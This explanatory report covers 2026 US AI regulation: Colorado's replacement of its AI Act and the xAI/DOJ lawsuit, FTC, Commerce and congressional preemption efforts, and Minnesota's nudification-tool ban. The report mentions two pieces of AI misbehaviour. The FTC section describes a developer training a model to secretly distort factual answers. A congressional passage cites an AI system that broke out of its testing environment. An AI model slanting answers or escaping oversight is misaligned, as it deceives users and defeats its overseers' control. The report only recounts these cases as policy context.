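DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the legislature removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The diversity exemption was part of the old definition of algorithmic discrimination, so it was removed too. The Justice Department had challenged both provisions.

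In Colorado, older laws that prohibit discrimination still apply to AI. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* warned businesses in the spring that civil rights, consumer protection and negligence law would still cover AI even if courts struck down laws like Colorado's. The new law also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A lender, for instance, could not use a contract to make its software supplier pay for the lender's own discrimination.

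Colorado gave up the requirement to look for discrimination before anyone complains. That is a loss for applicants, who seldom know why software ranked them low. The explanations and human review will help some of them, but EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such technology and that individuals still can't sue.

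### What is left of the lawsuit

By mid-November, the docket showed no ruling on the merits, no request for an injunction and no new complaint. The only entry since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

xAI's deadline depends on Weiser, who must adopt rules under the new law by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that he published a first draft on August 11 and took comments until October 26. If he adopts the rules on the last possible day, xAI will have until January 29 to ask for an injunction.

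At the October hearing, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least 12 months. Weiser's offer suggests that he expects to be able to enforce the new law against most companies in January, and so reads the court's order as protecting only xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine was less sure, and told clients in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's case might delay the law.

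xAI has less to complain about now. The new law leaves out chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions, if their terms of use prohibit such decisions. Grok's consumer terms already contain a ban of this kind. Businesses that use Grok for lending or health care could still bring xAI under the law, and the company could still object to the documents it would owe them. Those documents describe uses, data and known limits, though, which are much closer to plain facts than a judgment about discrimination.

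The Justice Department's complaint challenges only SB24-205, and only on equal protection grounds. Courts normally dismiss a request to block a law that no longer exists, so the department will have to bring a new claim against SB26-189 or withdraw from the case.

### How far the lawsuit caused the repeal

The timing makes the lawsuit look decisive. Colorado's legislators had failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025 and again that August. On about April 27, 2026, the local news site Rocky Mountain Voice reported that they still had not introduced a bill, with 16 days left in their session. They passed one before the session ended, immediately after the federal government joined the case.

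But Colorado's own officials had wanted to change the law for almost two years. Most of the following dates come from xAI's complaint, which cites them to show that even Colorado's leaders considered the law flawed:

- **May 2024:** Polis signed the law "with reservations" and asked legislators to reconsider it.
- **June 2024:** Polis, Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it.
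- **May 2025:** Polis, Weiser, three members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked for a delay until January 2027.
- **August 2025:** Weiser called the law "really problematic". A bill to repeal most of it became a five-month delay.
- **October 2025:** Polis convened a working group.
- **March 17, 2026:** The group published a draft that removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

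The last item is the strongest evidence, because the group published its draft 23 days before xAI sued. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the draft called for three years of record-keeping, special treatment for schools under federal student-privacy law, and rules from the attorney general on explaining different kinds of decision. SB26-189, the final law, includes all three. Rodriguez had also reacted favorably in March, telling Axios Denver that the group was trying to keep "the important parts of the policy".

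The late vote is also less suspicious than it looks. Legislators had introduced the original law, SB24-205, less than a month before their 2024 session ended. In 2026, they had to act by mid-May because that law would take effect on June 30, before their next regular session. Weiser's recent agreement not to enforce it for the time being, at least against xAI, may even have reduced the pressure on them.

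Law firms gave different explanations for the repeal. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* credits several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. Holland & Knight emphasizes months of legal and political pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement to a committee that arose from wider worries about overregulation, citing Trump's efforts and a European agreement of May 2026 as examples. The committee began work in October 2025, so neither the European agreement nor Trump's December order can have prompted it. The federal moratorium proposed in 2025 could have contributed, but Polis had supported it and did not need persuading.

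Taft's explanation fits the dates best. Even without the lawsuit, Colorado would probably have replaced the law in 2026 with much the same bill. The suit and the intervention may still have helped the bill pass so quickly by persuading some reluctant legislators that the old law would bring years of litigation, though no legislator is on record as giving that reason.

Other events in Colorado also count against fear of the federal government as an explanation. Weiser had said in December that he would challenge Trump's order if the administration withheld money over the law. In the same session, legislators passed a separate chatbot safety law that requires operators to estimate users' ages and respond to signs of suicide risk. The sponsors of SB26-189 included several Republicans as well as Brianna Titone, the Democrat who had dismissed Trump's order as "hot air".

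## Parallel efforts by federal agencies and Congress in 2026

The December 2025 order also assigned the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two White House advisers work that the task force could have used in court. By early December 2026, this work had not produced a published target for a lawsuit, a binding regulation or a statute.

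### The Commerce Department's missing list

The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for reviewing state AI laws, Whitford and Miller reported the next day in *Trump deadlines to discourage state AI laws come and go* (2026). Six weeks later, the review, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all still overdue, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). A White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead, and Commerce did not respond to Axios. The department had still published nothing by June 22, the Washington Legal Foundation reported.

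There is no public record that the list appeared after that. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws and named the order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main ones. It did not mention a Commerce list.

Nobody outside the government therefore knows which laws Commerce would have named. At least one group of lawmakers tried to influence the choice. In a letter to the department, published by the office of Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, they agreed with Trump that a patchwork of state rules threatened US leadership in AI. They also wrote that "existing laws of general applicability" already protect consumers from many AI risks, which implies that states need AI-specific laws less.

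There is also no public record of Commerce formally referring a law to the task force. Commerce officials, or the White House advisers whom the task force had to consult, could have suggested laws privately. But the Justice Department did not need a referral to intervene in Colorado on April 24, the same day Axios reported that the list was missing.

A list would have added little against Colorado's law, which Trump had already singled out. It would have been more useful against less obvious targets, such as California's SB 53. A careful federal study of what such a law costs companies in other states could have helped the department's lawyers show a burden on interstate commerce, which is otherwise hard to prove.

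Axios attributed the delays partly to the difficulty of writing new policies that would survive in court. The review was also politically difficult, because a consistent one might have had to criticize laws in Republican states. Publishing a list would have reassured some legislators, such as Virginia's Cliff Hayes, who could have compared his colleagues' AI bills with the listed laws instead of guessing which bills would endanger the state's broadband money. There is no evidence that Commerce delayed to keep legislators uncertain, but the uncertainty probably discouraged more bills than a short list would have.

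### Broadband conditions and the FCC

Commerce was also supposed to publish a notice by March 11 explaining how state AI laws would affect leftover money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. On April 1, Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, told clients that states were still waiting for clarity. The notice had still not appeared by June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. There is no public record of any state losing broadband money over an AI law.

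The threat may have worked better than a formal condition, which a state could have challenged in court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and it warned that they could become coercive. Congress had written the drinking-age condition, whereas the 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws, and the Senate had rejected a similar condition in July 2025. Commerce would therefore have had to find its authority in more general language.

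The task force's lawsuits also posed less of a financial threat to states than the order was meant to create, because a state that was sued could lose other grants only if an agency had first placed such a condition on them.

The FCC's deadline never arrived because it depended on Commerce's list. The FCC's chairman could have started sooner, but there is no sign that he opened the proceeding the order called for. A binding disclosure standard would have best matched Attorney General Bondi's phrase "existing Federal regulations", but the FCC probably lacked the power to adopt one.

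### The FTC's proposal on ideological outputs

Of the three agencies, only the FTC published anything it had been assigned. On July 1, sixteen weeks late, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement about AI companies that make their systems less accurate for ideological reasons. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

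Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask. Customers who ask a factual question therefore expect the most accurate answer the system can give. If the company has secretly trained the system to serve another goal, the answer misleads them, and the company may have violated the federal ban on deception. The FTC gives the example of a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

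The FTC does not treat a false answer as deceptive if it results from the limits of the technology, but a company could still break the law by misstating how often its system produces false answers.

Under the FTC's proposal, a company could not defend an undisclosed distortion by showing that a state law required it. The FTC concludes that such a state law would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its main example is Colorado, whose governor had signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law seven weeks earlier. In its announcement, the FTC still described Colorado's AI act as appearing to "coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. In the proposal, it discusses both versions of the law and objects to the new one because an AI company might be liable for discrimination by its customers and might alter its model to reduce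 that risk.

The new Colorado law is a poor example because it does not require developers to change any answers. Any pressure to do so would come from the risk of being sued when a customer discriminates, and older civil rights laws already create some of that pressure.

The FTC also weakened its own case for preemption by accepting that a company can avoid liability through disclosure. A prominent notice that customers see repeatedly could be enough, though a sentence deep in the terms of service might not be. A lender's software supplier could then obey both state and federal law by adjusting its model to satisfy a state and telling its customers that it had done so. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could instead argue obstacle preemption, on the grounds that state laws push companies toward changes that are hard to explain fully. But almost any rule that makes companies liable for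 harm gives them a reason to change their products, so a court that accepted this argument would have trouble limiting it.

The statement would have little legal force even if the FTC adopted it. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, calls it "curious" that the agency sought public comment on such a weak form of guidance. IAPP's *A view from DC* estimates that a binding trade rule takes about seven years.

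Even a binding rule would have limits. According to IAPP, creditors challenged a 1980s FTC rule against harsh debt-collection methods, arguing that it improperly overrode state laws that allowed some of those methods. A federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited it to direct conflicts with state law. Courts have consistently held that the FTC can't take over a whole field of law from the states.

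An FTC enforcement case might help the task force more than a policy statement would. If the FTC accused a company of deceiving customers by following a state law, the company would have an actual conflict between state and federal law to take to court, and the Justice Department could support the company. There is no public record of such a case.

Privacy and digital-rights groups asked the FTC to drop the proposal. EPIC wrote on July 31 that the "FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) agreed and also objected on First Amendment grounds. It argued that the FTC would become the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's vague wording would let officials informally pressure companies over what their models say.

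EFF's free-speech objection is awkward for the administration, which has complained that state AI laws restrict or compel speech. If a model's answers are protected expression, a federal agency that polices their ideology faces much the same constitutional problem as Colorado did. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it would punish only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works if a company advertises neutral answers and secretly slants them, but it is weaker if the FTC has to infer a promise of neutrality that the company never made.

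The comment period ended on July 31. Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" on November 29, and there is no public record of the FTC adopting a final version.

### The White House framework of March 2026

Congress could have solved the task force's main legal problem by expressly overriding state AI laws. On March 20, the White House published a four-page framework recommending that Congress do so and seeking what the order had called a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Axios described the framework as more a list of priorities than a detailed plan, and expected Republicans to struggle to fit all of it into one bill that Democrats would also support.

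The framework called for Congress to stop states from enforcing AI restrictions that address safety or discrimination, which would cover the laws of California, New York and Colorado. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while legislators in states with leading AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

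In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is a better measure of the growth the group expects from AI than of what state laws cost.

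Other proposals showed how hard it would be to agree on one bill. A draft described by Faegre Drinker would have overridden conflicting state laws except those that gave minors greater protection. But it would have restricted training on copyrighted works and required watermarks on AI content, which many AI companies would have disliked. In April, House Republicans released data-privacy bills and said they would turn to AI next.

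### The June draft in the House

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

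Obernolte and Trahan's draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate had rejected in 2025, and it offered federal rules in return. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, defined much as in SB 53, and could have been fined up to $1 million a day. They would also have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reports and whistleblower protections among the draft's other requirements.

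A document from Trahan's office, which Roll Call quotes, identified the main state laws affected:

- **California's AB 2013**, on training data, would have been overridden, along with part of another California law on watermarks.
- **Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois** would have been "federalized". Roll Call points out that the draft itself made no distinction between this and preemption.
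- **State attorneys general** would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards.

If Congress had passed the draft, the Justice Department would have had a strong case against any state that kept enforcing these laws. xAI would also have received, for three years, the relief from AB 2013 that a federal judge had denied it in March. The draft would have been less useful against laws on how companies use AI to make decisions about people, which is mostly what Colorado regulates. It would therefore have helped the department most against the frontier laws, which the department had not challenged.

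Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the draft set a maximum for state rules instead of a minimum. His group had already started an advertising campaign against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified overriding the states. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

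The critics' objection to the timing was reasonable, because three years is a long time in AI and states could not have responded during it to new dangers in how companies develop models. The draft was still a more serious offer than a bare moratorium, because the largest developers would have faced federal penalties and outside audits that California does not require.

### From a ceiling to a floor

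On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. They had developed it as part of the June framework, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats.

The sponsors had already narrowed the bill's preemption from all state laws on developing models to only new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill would have applied only to developers training models above 10²⁶ operations, and it expressly preserved general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' own purchases of AI. AB 2013 might have survived this version, since the training data summary it requires is not obviously a disclosure about risk.

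LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Several incidents had made lawmakers more worried about AI itself. In a statement released by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an advanced AI system that recently "broke out of its own developer's testing environment". In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treated this as part of a wider change of mood.

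In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies connected these fears to preemption. The signers cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" over the summer and asked for mandatory federal standards and independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to go further, writing that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

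Democrats won the House in the November 3 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changed its preemption clause to set a federal floor, so stronger state laws would remain in force.

The election probably contributed to the change, because any bill that fails to pass by early January must start again in a Democratic House. But there were other causes. Democrats had rejected the June draft within hours, and the July bill was already narrower. The September letter shows that both liberal and conservative groups supported a federal floor well before the election. The summer's incidents had also made it harder to argue that Congress should remove state safety laws before considering federal ones.

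Trahan may have lost her main Republican ally because of the change. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

### The three proposals pending in December

By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

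| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Form | Revision of a July House bill | Senate bill | House discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
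| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors had published an outline on the same day as Trahan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would let a federal AI center limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues think that is too long, given the pace of AI development.

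Maloy's support is notable because she represents Utah, where the White House opposed a state bill on frontier models in February. But she is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, and Trump could veto whatever passes. His own administration has become more willing to supervise AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

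A federal floor would not end the disputes over state laws. Judges or regulators would have to decide when a state law is more protective, which is not always obvious. For example, if federal law required a detailed incident report within ten days and a state required a brief one within three, the state's deadline would be stricter, but officials would learn less from its report. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would make such decisions. Trahan's office had not released the full text of the new bill by November 29.

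A federal floor, or minimum standard, would give the Justice Department a valid ground for challenging state AI laws weaker than that standard. A company would gain little from such a case because it would still have to meet the stricter federal rule. The state laws that the administration considers too burdensome would mostly stay in force.

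## Minnesota: the ban on AI nudification tools

Minnesota banned AI tools that alter a picture of a real person to make them appear nude, with only one legislator voting against the ban. xAI sued, and on August 18, 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief in the case. The department did not join the lawsuit, although it had joined xAI's suit in Colorado four months earlier. A trial judge let the state enforce the law, but a federal appeals court blocked it on October 2 without explaining why.

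### What HF 1606 forbids

The law, HF 1606, applies to suppliers of nudification tools, not their users. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one for them, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *New law bans access to nudification technology*. Advertising such a service is also illegal.

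To count as nudified, an image must show an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. It must also be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" the body part belongs to the person depicted, so a cartoon would not count. The term "intimate part" comes from the state's criminal code and covers the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

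The law can therefore apply to pictures that contain no nudity. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepted this in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It explained that a photo of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo is legal, but the ban covers an AI tool that alters a photo of a fully dressed person to show them in one.

Legislators exempted tools that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by legislative staff. Photoshop's maker is therefore not liable when someone uses the software to alter a photo by hand, but a service that produces the same picture from a typed request breaks the law.

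The state does not have to prove that a company knew about the image or intended anyone to make it. A company can be liable even if its terms forbid nudification and its filters usually prevent it. According to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*, the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Ten uses by one person could therefore cost a company $5 million. The person in the picture can also sue for damages.

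The House passed the bill 132–1 on April 23 and the Senate passed it 65–0 six days later. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1. Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services, according to MultiState.

Three women had told a House committee in February that a man they knew and trusted had nudified pictures of them. One testified that he had done the same to more than 80 others, and that he had taken the family photo he used of her from her private Facebook account. Legislators also received a study from RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence group, estimating that a new image-editing tool had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification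 ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) identifies the tool as part of Grok, xAI's chatbot. HF 1606 does not use "sexualized" as its test, so the study did not count violations of the law, but it does suggest the scale of the problem.

### The free speech case against the ban

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in federal court on July 27. It relied on the First Amendment alone, AI Challenge Watch reports, and left out the interstate commerce claim it had made in Colorado. A commerce claim would have been hard to win here, because xAI told the court that it could switch off the feature selectively.

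The company agrees that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without consent. It mainly argues that the law is overbroad, meaning it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harmful images. It also argues that the law is content-based and so must pass strict scrutiny.

Minnesota answers that it is regulating a tool, not speech. In its brief, the state compares Grok's image generator to computer code for printing guns, and quotes a court that compared another banned technology to lock picks sold for breaking into bookstores. xAI relies on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on ink and paper. The state replies that a newspaper brought that case to protect its own speech, while Grok only helps users make pictures.

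The state's position is hard to reconcile with how the law works. The law allows a tool that adds a hat to someone's photo but bans one that removes a shirt, so an official has to look at the picture to know whether the company broke the law. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that is content-based on its face is subject to strict scrutiny even if legislators had good motives. The Court has since narrowed *Reed*, but Minnesota's brief relies heavily on an older case that treated the government's purpose as the main consideration.

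The core of the ban might survive even under strict scrutiny. The First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material or obscenity, and in *State v. Casillas* (2020) Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's "revenge porn" law under strict scrutiny. But that law contained several exceptions and applied to people who intentionally shared private sexual images without consent, while HF 1606 requires neither intent nor lack of consent.

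As an example of satire, xAI describes an image that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The state says that the law exempts parody because parody is not realistic, and that anyone who wants such an image can make it in Photoshop. This response misses part of the problem, because the law's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the *body part* is real, not the scene. A picture of a senator in a boxing ring could meet that test if the chest looked like the senator's, even if the picture was obviously a joke.

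**Consent.** According to Gizmodo, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the judge that "the state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves". The state responds that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can take one. Few people would lose much from this part of the ban, but a judge applying strict scrutiny would ask why Minnesota could not have exempted consenting adults.

**Liability without knowledge.** xAI argues that companies will block legal images to avoid fines for illegal ones. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a city ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Minnesota cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which let copyright owners sue the makers of file-sharing software. The companies in *Grokster* had promoted their software for illegal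 copying, but a company can be liable under HF 1606 without promoting illegal use.

Minnesota's better answer is that xAI can identify illegal use and has failed to stop it. The state cites xAI's own statement that it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2026. The figures could also mean that xAI looks harder for illegal use than its competitors do, but they make it difficult to argue that its terms of service are enough.

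The outcome may depend most on whether the harm happens when an image is made or when it is shared. xAI says existing laws on publishing fake intimate images would protect victims with less effect on speech. But Molly Kelley, one of the women who testified, said in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that "the harm here is at creation". If she is right, a law against publication is a less effective alternative, because it applies only after someone has made and shared the picture. Such laws also depend on finding the person responsible, and RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who that is.

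Minnesota also argues that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf, since xAI's own rules forbid them to do what the law prohibits. This argument is probably wrong, because xAI faces the fines itself and the Supreme Court let booksellers assert their customers' free speech rights in *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988).

xAI faces a bigger obstacle because it wants the court to invalidate the entire law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required such challengers to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. xAI has plausible examples of legal pictures that the ban would cover, but the state says xAI has offered no evidence of how common they are. A judge could find some of the examples convincing and still leave most of the law in place.

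### What the Justice Department filed

The department filed its statement of interest the day before the hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Its formal position was narrower than the support for xAI that several headlines described. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on the injunction, and Gizmodo likewise found no explicit request to grant it. *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (Mealey's, 2026) describes the filing neutrally, as "comparing and contrasting" state and federal law.

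According to Constantin, the department compared HF 1606 with two federal statutes. The PROTECT Act of 2003 covers child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that look like real children. The Take It Down Act of 2025 (Public Law 119–12) covers intimate images of adults and children and is much closer to Minnesota's law.

| | HF 1606 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Whoever owns or controls the tool | People who publish images, and platforms that fail to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
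| What triggers liability | A user's access to or use of the tool, even if nobody shares the image | Publication or a threat to publish; for platforms, failure to remove |
| Body parts covered | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, breast | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple; also some sexual acts |
| Knowledge | Not required | Publishers must act knowingly |
| Consenting adults | No exception | Publishing with consent is legal |
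| Main exception | Tools that need substantial human skill | Matters of public concern, for images of adults |
| Penalty | Civil, up to $500,000 per violation | Up to two years in prison for publishing images of adults, three for minors |

Constantin gives the example of a shirtless man. The federal act does not treat a man's bare chest as intimate, but Minnesota's definition lists "breast" without limiting it to women. In its brief, the state suggests that a judge who finds the term unclear should refer the question to the Minnesota Supreme Court.

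The department was right that HF 1606 goes further than federal law, but that alone does not make the Minnesota law invalid. Congress did not write the Take It Down Act to override state laws, and a company can obey both statutes by blocking nudification and removing any images that users report. The comparison helps xAI's free speech argument more, because a narrower federal law is evidence that Minnesota could have protected people with fewer restrictions. It is therefore fair to say that the filing supports xAI in practice, even though the department did not ask the judge for anything specific.

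The statement also repeated the administration's usual argument against state AI laws. According to Gizmodo, it warned that in a race with foreign adversaries, "states must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that hinder national and economic security. The department does not seem to have explained how a ban on nudification tools would affect that race.

Neither Constantin nor Gizmodo mentions the AI Litigation Task Force. The best evidence of a connection is Constantin's report that Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general and the task force's vice chair, signed the statement. But Woodward also supervised the Civil Division and could have signed in that role, so his signature does not establish that the statement was the task force's work.

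### Two refusals from the trial judge

xAI asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the ban was due to start. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 in a two-page *Order* (2026), reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. Frank had also told the two sides to discuss keeping things as they were until a hearing. They could not agree, whereas Colorado's attorney general had accepted a pause within weeks of xAI's suit there.

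Frank held the hearing on August 19. xAI's lawyers proposed using definitions from the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's existing deepfake law. The state's lawyer, Janine Kimble, argued that terms of service are not enough if users can still generate the images. The same day, the state asked Frank to dismiss the whole case.

On September 4, Frank refused a preliminary injunction in a 14-page decision. He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win and called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He gave two main reasons:

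- **Delay.** If xAI had truly feared irreparable harm, he wrote, it "would have acted more quickly". Its failure to do so strongly suggested that no such harm existed.
- **Balance of harms.** He found that this factor and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, which had passed the law almost unanimously to address harm that xAI did not dispute. The judge cited the RAINN figures on sexualized images, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports.

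Judges in free speech cases normally start with the merits, because a likely First Amendment violation usually counts as irreparable harm. But the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had recently become stricter about this. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), it reversed an injunction in a First Amendment case because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm without examining it separately.

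Frank also had a local precedent on delay. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a satirist and a state legislator challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, and a trial judge refused an injunction partly because the legislator had waited so long. The Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in early 2026. It also declined to advise the challengers on the constitutional questions, saying it "does not sit to dispense guidance", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

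The comparison with *Kohls* is imperfect because that suit came more than a year after the election law took effect, while xAI sued before the nudification ban started, 81 days after Walz signed HF 1606. Minnesota's better comparison was with its new ban on prediction markets, which allow people to bet on future events. That ban was due to take effect the same day, August 1, but its opponents had filed three lawsuits by June 3, early enough for a judge to rule before August 1.

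xAI's claim of harm was also mixed. The state said the company had shown only financial losses, and small ones, because it could adjust its tool. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, and eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* describes a product that had already changed by the time Frank ruled. That makes compliance look manageable. But if xAI disabled more than nudification, Minnesotans also lost the ability to make legal pictures, which is the kind of harm the First Amendment is concerned with.

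The Justice Department had taken no position on the injunction, and Frank did not reject its reading of the federal statutes but decided the motion on other grounds. Klasfeld's description of the ruling as a defeat for the department as well as for xAI is therefore a little overstated. The department's warning about national security could have counted toward the public interest, but it did not change the outcome.

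### The appeals court's one sentence

xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. It also asked Frank to block the law until the appeal was over, and he refused, Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on September 9. The company then made the same request to the Eighth Circuit. It disputed that it had delayed and said that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

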